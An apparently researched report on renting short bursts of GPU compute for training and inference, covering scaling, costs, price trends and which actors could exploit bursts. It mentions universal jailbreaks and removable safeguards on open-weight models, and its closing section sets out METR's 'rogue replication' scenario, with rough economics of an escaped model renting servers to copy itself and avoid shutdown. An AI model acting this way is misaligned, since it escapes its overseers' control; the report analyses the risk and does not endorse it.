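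In another experiment, which resembles a short burst of rented capacity, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of chips and added more for half of the work. With four times as many chips during that half, training took 62 per cent of the original time, which is what perfect scaling would give. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80 per cent. Doubling the chips did not speed up conventional training at all, because moving the model to the new machines and communicating over longer distances offset the gain.

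The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run. A customer could therefore combine spare chips from several providers, including interruptible machines, and no single provider would host the whole run. But each site needs enough closely connected chips to train a full copy of the model, so single GPUs scattered across a marketplace would not be enough to train a large model.

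### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The discussion so far has been about pretraining, in which a new model learns from a huge body of text. A burst of rented chips helps most with pretraining, because pretraining takes the most computation and its large datasets allow large batches.

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with a much smaller dataset and often doesn't need a burst. Training requires about six FLOP per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. One server with eight H100s could do that in under four hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Using many more servers would mean splitting a small dataset into large batches, which leaves few training steps. A burst is more useful for fine-tuning many versions at once to see which works best.

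In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at its tasks is inference, so scattered servers can share that work. But the model can't learn from an attempt until it ends. If the longest attempt in each round takes ten minutes and training needs 1,000 rounds, the run will last at least about a week, however many chips the developer rents. Developers can start new attempts before the previous round ends, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by older versions of itself.

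Within each round, reinforcement learning may be able to use very large batches, because averaging over more attempts reduces noise. McCandlish and colleagues expected more noise in complex tasks, where luck affects the score and it is hard to tell which action earned it. Their evidence came from video games, so it is only a rough guide to language models. A short burst of rented chips probably helps most when attempts are short and numerous, and least when each takes hours.

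### The same run in 90 days, nine days and one day

The $1 million budget paid for 333,000 hours on H100s, or 4.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 63-billion-parameter model on 1.26 trillion tokens. The table holds this amount of computation fixed and varies the planned length of the run. It assumes batches of 1,024 documents with 4,096 tokens each, 75 seconds to save a checkpoint and ten minutes to restart after a failure.

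| | 90 days | 9 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 154 | 1,540 | 13,900 |
| Time per step | 26 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| Time between failures, if each chip fails once a year | 57 hours | 5.7 hours | 38 minutes |
| Time added by failures and checkpoints | 3% | 11% | 52% |
| The same, if each chip fails once in five years | 1% | 4% | 17% |
| Largest run with good utilisation, from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

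The 90-day run can easily be done on 20 servers. The nine-day run is still manageable, because combining the gradients takes about 0.6 seconds of each 2.6-second step and can overlap with the arithmetic. Its 1,540 chips are within AWS's limit of 2,048, but they would require four Capacity Blocks, which might be in different data centres. If they were, each site would need a connection of about 16 gigabits per second in each direction using the Google team's method, ten times what the 90-day run would need.

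The supply of chips is the first limit on the one-day run. A newcomer has almost no chance of renting 13,900 H100s in one hall at short notice, and linking several sites would require connections of almost 150 gigabits per second.

Even if enough chips were available, the batch size would limit the run. There would be over 1,700 servers but only 1,024 documents per batch, and combining the gradients would take twice the time allowed for the whole step. Splitting each copy of the model across eight servers would solve the gradient problem, but each copy would then get only about five documents per step. In a simple pipeline with eight stages, servers processing five documents one at a time would be idle 58 per cent of the time.

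A batch of 4,096 documents would give each copy about 19, enough for a more advanced schedule that removes nearly all the waiting. Merrill and colleagues also saw the critical batch size level off at 4,096. Based on Zhang and colleagues' fit and the 2018 formula, training with this batch would take about 30 per cent more data than the minimum, compared with 8 per cent for the smaller batch.

Failures would then add another 17 to 52 per cent to the run, so finishing within a day would require still more chips. The run is further from the limits set by the basic speed of the hardware. It is about a fifth of the largest run possible in a day with good utilisation under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, though their estimate is too rough to guarantee that margin. With unlimited chips, the unavoidable delays in 300,000 steps would total only about 18 minutes.

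A company that can negotiate for 4,600 chips in one place could more realistically aim for a three-day run, though failures and checkpoints would add 8 to 24 per cent to the time. A newcomer limited to AWS's 2,048 chips would need almost a week even if nothing failed.

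## What does a burst buy once a model is trained?

A burst of rented chips can run many copies of a trained model at once, allowing more attempts at a hard problem or more finished tasks in a day. But a single long chain of reasoning takes almost as long on a thousand servers as on one. Extra attempts help most when the model has some chance of succeeding and a computer can check the answers.

### Attempts, reasoning and agents

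The simplest way to spend more on inference is to give a model the same problem many times. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so repeated attempts can take different approaches. A hundred servers can make a hundred attempts in the time one server needs for one, so a customer can shorten this kind of work almost in proportion to the number of servers rented.

Longer reasoning is much harder to speed up by adding chips, because the model writes one token at a time and each depends on those before it. At 30 tokens a second, a million tokens take more than nine hours. Spreading the model over more chips helps up to a point. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is 140 gigabytes, which eight H100s can read in about five milliseconds. More chips could read the parameters faster, but they would also have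 to exchange results at every layer of the model, and those delays don't shrink as chips are added.

A customer can also divide a project among several agents, but this saves time only on the parts that can be split. By Amdahl's law, if the agents can share 90 per cent of the work, 100 of them finish it about nine times as fast as one. Checking a thousand separate programs for faults can be split completely, while research is harder to split because one result often determines the next question. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argued that such limits could slow progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

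Someone with a fixed budget may have to choose between running a model for longer and training it further. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, if a model can solve a task with more inference, paying for that inference is often more efficient than paying for more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved otherwise, largely because they learn to make good use of longer outputs.

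### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

For a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the formula gives these results:

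| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 459 | 99% |

When a task may take many attempts, a burst saves time but wastes some computing. If each attempt takes ten hours and has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone with one machine who stops at the first success will need 100 attempts on average, or about six weeks. Someone with 459 machines has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success within ten hours but pays for all 459 attempts, about 4.6 times the average cost of using one machine.

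### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If one fails because the model doesn't know a technique, the others will probably fail too. Problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's attempts succeed 1 per cent of the time on average, because it has a 2 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve 43 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent if all were equally hard.

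In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight DeepSeek model repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in public software projects. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. If every fault had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would have fixed 58 per cent with five attempts at each.

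Even so, the improvement was large. The best single-attempt result from any system had been 43 per cent, so many attempts let a weaker model beat a stronger model's single try. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. When it does, each doubling of the bill raises that share by about the same amount, in this case roughly five percentage points.

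These gains are useful only if someone can find the correct answer among the failures. SWE-bench has automatic tests that check each answer. Without a test, picking at random from 100 answers, one of them right, gives a 1 per cent chance of success, no better than a single attempt. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when the right one is rare. Even a test that accepts just 1 per cent of wrong answers would, in this example, pass about one wrong answer for every right one.

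Mathematical proofs and computer code suit a burst because a machine can check them quickly. If checking an answer takes a week in a laboratory, renting more chips produces more candidate answers but doesn't speed up the check.

### What repeated attempts achieved in 2026

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

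The team then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. It solved five conjectures across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. The original test cost about $20,000.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 | 5–19 hours |
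| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 | 8–17 hours |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

The model's chances clearly differed between problems. It succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or 7 per cent. With that chance on every attempt, it would have solved about 11 of the 56 other conjectures, which got an average of three attempts each. It solved none of them, but it solved two conjectures on every attempt. Some of the successes also repeated each other. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged the two disproofs of No. 1 to be essentially the same, and found only three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of No. 74.

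The average cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 in the original test to $44,000 across all attempts. The extra $200,000 brought only three more solutions, although some of it was spent repeating problems the model had already solved. One of the three nearly counted towards the original result. The team had metered GPT-6 Astra at an older model's prices, about half the true ones, so it accidentally allowed more than $500 per attempt. The model disproved No. 1 for $405 in that run, but the team left this out of the score because it was over the limit.

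A much larger burst might have done far better, or no better. If the model had a 1 per cent chance of success on every attempt at the other 56 conjectures, there would still be an 18 per cent chance that it failed 172 times in a row. At that success rate, a hundred attempts at each conjecture would solve about 35 of them and cost around $6 million, based on the experiment's average of roughly $1,100 per attempt. If the true chance was zero, the same attempts would solve none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) left a systematic test of larger budgets to future work.

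By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). AI companies have disclosed little about how much computing such results take, so the AI solutions could reflect a better model, more computing or both.

### What the cyber tests show about token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its newest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company and has no planted weakness. A model succeeds if it recovers the encoded password of a particular administrator account, so success is easy to check.

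GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

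Even when every attempt succeeds, running several at once can shorten the wait. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Someone who started 12 runs together and stopped the rest when the first finished could get a result in about a third of the median time, for around $700. No single run goes faster, but one may happen to find a shorter route, which partly gets around the limit on long reasoning.

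AISI's earlier tests also suggest that larger token budgets raise success rates. In a set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Two leading models still solved nearly all of the longest of these tasks, and AISI said that without the limit, success rates would be too high to estimate how long a task the models could manage (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). The median Zero Energy run used 29 times that token limit, so a model held to it would probably have failed.

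On the earlier ranges, results varied between attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate attack, in six of ten attempts, and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. If attempts at The Last Ones were independent, Mythos Preview would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts, and GPT-5.5 would have a 97 per cent chance in ten.

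A real intruder can't count on unlimited attempts, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, and a mistake in its router settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are therefore a more reliable guide to the cost of a given amount of inference than to an attacker's chances against a real company.

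### How much work can a rented cluster do in a day?

What a burst buys depends on how many conversations each copy of the model can handle at once. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. A 70-billion-parameter open-weight model occupies 140 gigabytes, leaving 500 for its working memory of the text in each conversation. In a common design for a model of this size, that working memory takes about a third of a megabyte per token. A hundred conversations averaging 10,000 tokens each need about 330 gigabytes, so they fit.

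The chips must read the parameters and the working memory, 470 gigabytes in total, to write the next token in all 100 conversations. At the H100's top memory speed this takes about 18 milliseconds, which would allow 56 tokens a second in each conversation. We assume that real software reaches 30, that the server is always busy, that an H100 costs $3 an hour, and that reading prompts and waiting for other programs take no time. The larger cluster below has 2,048 chips, the most that AWS lets one organisation book in Capacity Blocks.

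| | One server (8 H100s) | 256 servers (2,048 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 1 | 256 |
| Conversations at once | 100 | 25,600 |
| Tokens written per second | 3,000 | 768,000 |
| Tokens written per day | 259 million | 66 billion |
| Rent per day | $576 | $147,000 |

If one attempt at a problem takes a million tokens, the large cluster can make 25,600 attempts in just over nine hours for about $57,000. If the attempts are independent, the cluster has a 92 per cent chance of solving a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries. The single server can make 100 attempts in the same time for about $220.

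Agents often work with much longer texts, which reduces these figures sharply. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, the server has room for only 15 conversations and generates about a ninth as many tokens in total. Other models may do better, because some store less per token and mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters at a time. A buyer can replace these assumptions with measurements for a particular chip and model from InferenceX. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes this public benchmark, which includes long coding sessions by agents.

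Inference depends so much on memory and the connections between chips that FLOP are a poor guide to inference capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For the 70-billion-parameter model, eight H200s have about twice as much memory available for conversations as eight H100s, but at late-November prices they cost more than twice as much to rent, so the H100 may still be slightly better value. The H200 is better value for larger models.

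Converting tokens into human work is much less certain. Casey Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the 2,048 chips would do 98,000 hours of work in a day at $1.50 per hour, as much as 12,000 people do in an eight-hour shift. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the cost of using AI at about 3 per cent of a human's for tasks that leading models succeed at half the time.

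These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A newcomer's cluster is also much smaller than those of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, almost 600 times the 12,000 above, though the two estimates use different methods.

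### Renting chips or buying output

A customer can also get a burst of capacity without renting chips. AI companies sell their models' output through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The company runs the model on its own chips and charges for each token.

Paying per token through an API is simpler for most customers because they have no machines to set up and pay nothing when idle. The server in the example above costs $24 an hour, which comes to $2.22 per million tokens written if it is always busy, but $22 if it is busy only a tenth of the time. An API customer pays the same price per token either way. Renting makes more sense for a team that can keep the chips busy throughout or needs to control the model.

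Customers who use an API and customers who rent chips both face limits on how suddenly they can scale up. API providers commonly cap the number of requests or tokens an account can use per minute, and raise the cap for customers with a payment record. A customer who wants thousands of simultaneous conversations may have to negotiate, much as the IceCube team did with cloud managers. Someone who rents chips has no token cap but has to find enough chips.

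The biggest difference between selling API access and renting out chips is how much the provider can see of what the customer is doing. An API provider's computers process every prompt and answer, so the company can screen them, refuse some requests and close accounts. A cloud provider knows which account rented how many chips and for how long, but the customer installs the model, and the provider doesn't normally read the prompts.

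In December 2025 AISI reported that safeguards had improved considerably, but it still found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's refusals, in every system it tested. It described open-weight models as "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips can remove any filter around it and retrain the model to stop refusing. The retraining may take only a few hours on one server.

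The most capable models are usually closed, meaning that the developer doesn't let anyone download them, so renters can't run them on rented compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared models on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly had the top scores. Ordinary API customers also can't buy exactly what AISI tested on Zero Energy, because the public versions of those models have safeguards against cyberattacks, as Engadget noted.

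Some companies combine the two approaches by hosting open-weight models and selling their output through an API. Their customers can get a burst of capacity without managing chips and choose among competing hosts. The host processes the prompts and could screen them, but a customer who objects can switch hosts or rent chips and run the same model privately.

### Is a completed task still getting cheaper?

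The price of a token is a poor measure of the price of a finished task, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the token price at the time. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year from April 2024 to November 2025. Across all models, it fell roughly half as fast.

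*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, reports an even faster fall. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, again counting the tokens used. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In early 2025, reaching a given score on the science test with OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

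Zhu is more cautious in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). After adjusting for ability, Zhu found that posted prices per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no clear fall in the last seven months. Estimates of the yearly change in price per completed task ranged from a 44 per cent fall to a 120 per cent rise, depending on the method and period, and none was clearly different from zero. Zhu withdrew a per-task result from the paper's August version.

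This is weaker evidence against a fall than it may seem. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had found to be the cheapest at some level of ability. Zhu acknowledges that the 13-fold estimate can't be tested with this data.

Zhu's index also covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other two studies mainly follow a buyer who always switches to the best value. Most businesses don't switch that readily, but someone planning a single burst can. For that buyer, the rapid fall in the price of work that models can already do is the better guide, although the tests may exaggerate that fall because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

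Prices seem to fall fastest for new abilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of a given score fell by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reached it and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. The Zero Energy results fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within about three months of GPT-6 Astra, and its median run cost 61 per cent less.

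By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of using the best model available rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. Redwood Research attributes the rising bills to models completing longer tasks, and finds that their cost relative to human labour hasn't increased. A buyer who always wants the newest ability therefore needs a growing budget.

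A buyer with a fixed task can benefit from waiting. If the cost of an attempt falls by 47 per cent in a quarter, the money that buys 100 attempts today will buy 189 in three months. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 63 to 85 per cent.

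## Who could use a burst to gain dangerous capability quickly?

A burst of rented chips most helps someone who already has a capable model and lacks only the hardware to run or improve it. Few actors fit that description. Leading AI companies have the best models, but they already hold far more chips than they could rent at short notice. A small group can rent chips, but the only models it can download are open-weight ones. A state under export controls could train a model abroad and run it at home, if it could find thousands of chips in one place. AI agents have run up cloud bills and misused other people's chips, but there seems to be no documented case of one renting compute for itself with its own money.

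### The hardware overhang argument

The fear that plentiful chips could cause a sudden jump in AI progress is older than today's rental market. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. People can then divert that hardware to the new software and soon have a great many such systems running. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, puts more weight on algorithms. If current methods waste most of a computer's power, a better method might run human-level AI on a small fraction of the hardware in use, and the AI's owner could copy it onto the rest.

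Some people who worried about AI concluded that companies should build it faster, so that the most capable models would always need most of the world's chips. They reasoned that no single discovery could then release thousands of such models at once, and society would have time to adapt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this argument and rejects it because researchers are still too far from knowing how to align AI with human intentions.

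Hourly rental makes an overhang easier to exploit. Someone with new software doesn't have to buy chips or persuade the owners of existing chips to change business, and can rent a server soon after the last customer leaves.

The argument now relies more on feedback than on idle machines. The idea of feedback goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue that ordinary improvements in AI software could speed up AI research, even without a sudden leap in ability to start the process. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research, which leads to further gains. They warn that compute thresholds and other rules based on hardware would soon be out of date for the leading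 developers.

### Is there any hardware to spare?

The usual reply is that little hardware is left to divert, as buyers found in the shortage of early 2026. Large orders are also expensive and easy to notice, because a buyer who needs thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with one of the few providers that have them.

This is a good argument against the idea that a newcomer could suddenly take control of a vast cluster, though it was weaker in December, after the market had eased, than in March. It is also weaker for a company that already controls the chips, because that company can divert busy chips as well as idle ones. It only has to give up the work the busy chips were doing.

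Gradual progress is another reason to doubt a single leap. A model that can make some use of a huge stock of chips will usually arrive before a slightly stronger one that can make good use of it. People will therefore exploit much of the overhang before the stronger model arrives. The exception is a task where a model achieves nothing until it can complete every step. On such a task, a small improvement could make thousands of copies useful at once.

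### A leading AI company

A leading company gains little from a burst that a newcomer can buy. Even the cluster of 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was offering would add only 12 per cent to the roughly 425,000 chips that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could cover.

Such a company can create a larger burst from its own machines. *ROSE* (2026) notes that companies build the clusters that serve their users for peak demand, so many of the GPUs are underused at other times. It presents a reinforcement learning system that uses this spare capacity to run the training model's attempts at tasks. Engineers have to keep responses fast when user demand surges and limit the traffic between clusters. If a company has 200,000 chips serving users and a quarter of that capacity is free on average, it can use the equivalent of 50,000 chips without renting any or telling anyone.

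Companies also move compute between uses. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 per cent. How much such a shift can accelerate AI research depends on whether researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute.

### Does compute limit AI research?

AI research needs labour to think of ideas and compute to test them. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, labour could become abundant very quickly while the stock of chips stays the same. Optimists about fast progress think the extra labour would get more research out of the same compute, through better ideas, more careful choice of experiments and small trials in place of large ones. Sceptics think the important ideas eventually need a large test that uses a lot of compute, however many researchers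 there are.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely replace the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions.

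Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort F, where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute:

F = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

The table shows how many times research effort would multiply under this formula if compute and labour had equal weight. A related formula applies when σ is exactly 1.

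| Change in inputs | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times the labour | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited labour | 2 | no limit | no limit |
| 100 times the labour, twice the compute | 3.9 | 14 | 33 |

The last row shows how much the value of a burst depends on σ. Once labour is abundant, doubling the compute almost doubles research effort if σ is 0.5, but adds only about 8 per cent if σ is 2. Leading companies would therefore pay the most for extra chips in a world where compute limits AI research.

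### Why the estimates of σ disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their main estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using much more of it per researcher.

They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run on models close in size to the company's largest. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

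The two results come from the same 27 observations, so the disagreement is about what researchers need. The first estimate is more relevant if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, and the second is more relevant if they don't.

The available data aren't enough to answer the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. But Epoch AI's later analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending found that experiments used about 90 per cent of research and development compute, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the error could distort both. It would distort the second more, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

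Whether software progress could accelerate out of control depends heavily on whether compute and labour are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress could explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed staff of humans would have set off the explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion is possible as long as the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

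Human labour can also be the bottleneck. Tadepalli considers a company with unlimited compute whose AI can do only a share α of research tasks. If L is the capacity of its human researchers and σ now measures how well one research task can replace another, then

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

If σ is 0.5, a company whose AI can do half the tasks cannot exceed four times its human capacity, however many chips it rents. If the AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 100 times.

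### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and colleagues look for a threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. It requires that

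(return to research) × (gain in research effort from a more capable model) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They set the gain from better algorithms at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise with training compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

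The observed gain seems to be below the threshold. Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive in spring 2026, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index over roughly that period, so a fourfold gain works out to 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its 2025 models did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

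The 15 per cent threshold depends on uncertain estimates, so the observed 9 per cent may not be safely below it. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9. But if research effort is now growing fivefold a year because companies run so many AI agents, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what companies should measure than as evidence that an acceleration is still some way off.

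The same paper explains how a compute shortage could create a new kind of overhang. Many past improvements in algorithms gave larger gains at larger scale. In an extreme version, better algorithms stop raising capability once they need more training compute than the company has, and a large burst would then deliver the delayed gains all at once. However, developers may have found methods that suit large scale only because their budgets were growing, and a company short of chips might look for different ones. The burst would also have to be large compared with the compute the company already has, so it would more likely come from the company's own serving clusters or a new data centre than from the rental market.

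### A small group with money

A small group has far less to build on. A budget of $1 million pays for about a sixth of the computation that went into DeepSeek's V3, and the group would need engineers who could use that computation well. Training a dangerous model from scratch is therefore a poor use of a burst, and running or adapting an open-weight model is more realistic. Better safeguards on hosted models could make that option more attractive. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert took ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later.

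A burst helps with some kinds of harm more than others. Someone who wants advice needs only one conversation, which takes a fraction of one server. The institute found that novices could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Running thousands of extra copies would not speed up the laboratory work, but it would speed up a search for weaknesses in a large amount of software, because the copies can divide the search among themselves. About $150,000 a day would pay for over 25,000 conversations at once.

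Skill can replace much of that compute. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave a model for hacking tasks. With these changes, the model reached the same success rate using about 13 per cent of the tokens, so an expert team with one server could match a less skilled team with almost eight. A burst helps the less skilled team catch up, but only on tasks where the model can succeed at all.

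Speed matters most just after a new ability becomes available. The cost of developing a model with a given ability falls quickly, so the institute expects strong safeguards on leading models to delay misuse rather than prevent it. Defenders can use the delay to repair weaknesses. A group with a few chips might need months to exploit a newly released open-weight model on a large scale, but a burst of rented compute could cut that to days. If defenders need a few weeks to make repairs, the burst could let the group attack before they finish.

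### A state cut off from chips

A state under export controls is likely to have money and engineers but too few advanced chips. A burst does little to meet its general computing needs, because renting 2,048 chips for a week provides only as much chip time as running 39 chips for a year, and the state could probably get 39 chips by other means. For this reason, Chinese companies that use foreign clouds have mostly sought long leases.

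A burst is more useful for a single training run, because the finished model is a file that can run on scattered and older hardware. A state could do its trial runs on its own chips, rent a cluster abroad for the final run, and copy the model home. A provider that found out afterwards could close the account but couldn't take the model back.

The required cluster is large, but a state might be able to rent one. Training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which 8,000 chips of the same speed could provide in about 15 days. Moonshot discussed renting that many, so the size alone would not make the request implausible. The state would still need a provider willing to rent out the chips for two weeks instead of several years, at a price that makes up for the lost lease. It would also have to move its training software to unfamiliar chips with little time to fix mistakes. The resulting model would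 be well behind those of the leading companies, which train on larger clusters for longer.

### An AI system acting without permission

METR has described how AI systems might spread outside human control, which it calls "rogue replication". In this scenario, a model escapes from its developer or someone steals it. The model then earns or steals money, pays for compute to run more copies of itself, and avoids attempts to shut it down. Rental would matter more to such a system than to any human actor, because the system would start with no chips of its own.

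Hourly rental would let an AI system add copies of itself as fast as its income grew. Suppose each copy needs a server with eight H100s, which rents for $24 an hour, and earns $36 an hour. Each copy then covers its own rent and half the rent of another. If the system had to buy its servers at $320,000 each, a copy that already had one would pay no rent but would still need more than a year to save enough for a second. In practice, the copies would soon compete for the same paid work and the same few available servers, and each copy of a leading model may need more than one server.

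Cloud providers generally expect a human or company to pay. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which GPU owners list their machines and AI agents bid for them, paying from their own cryptocurrency wallets. The paper describes a design and does not report agents doing this.

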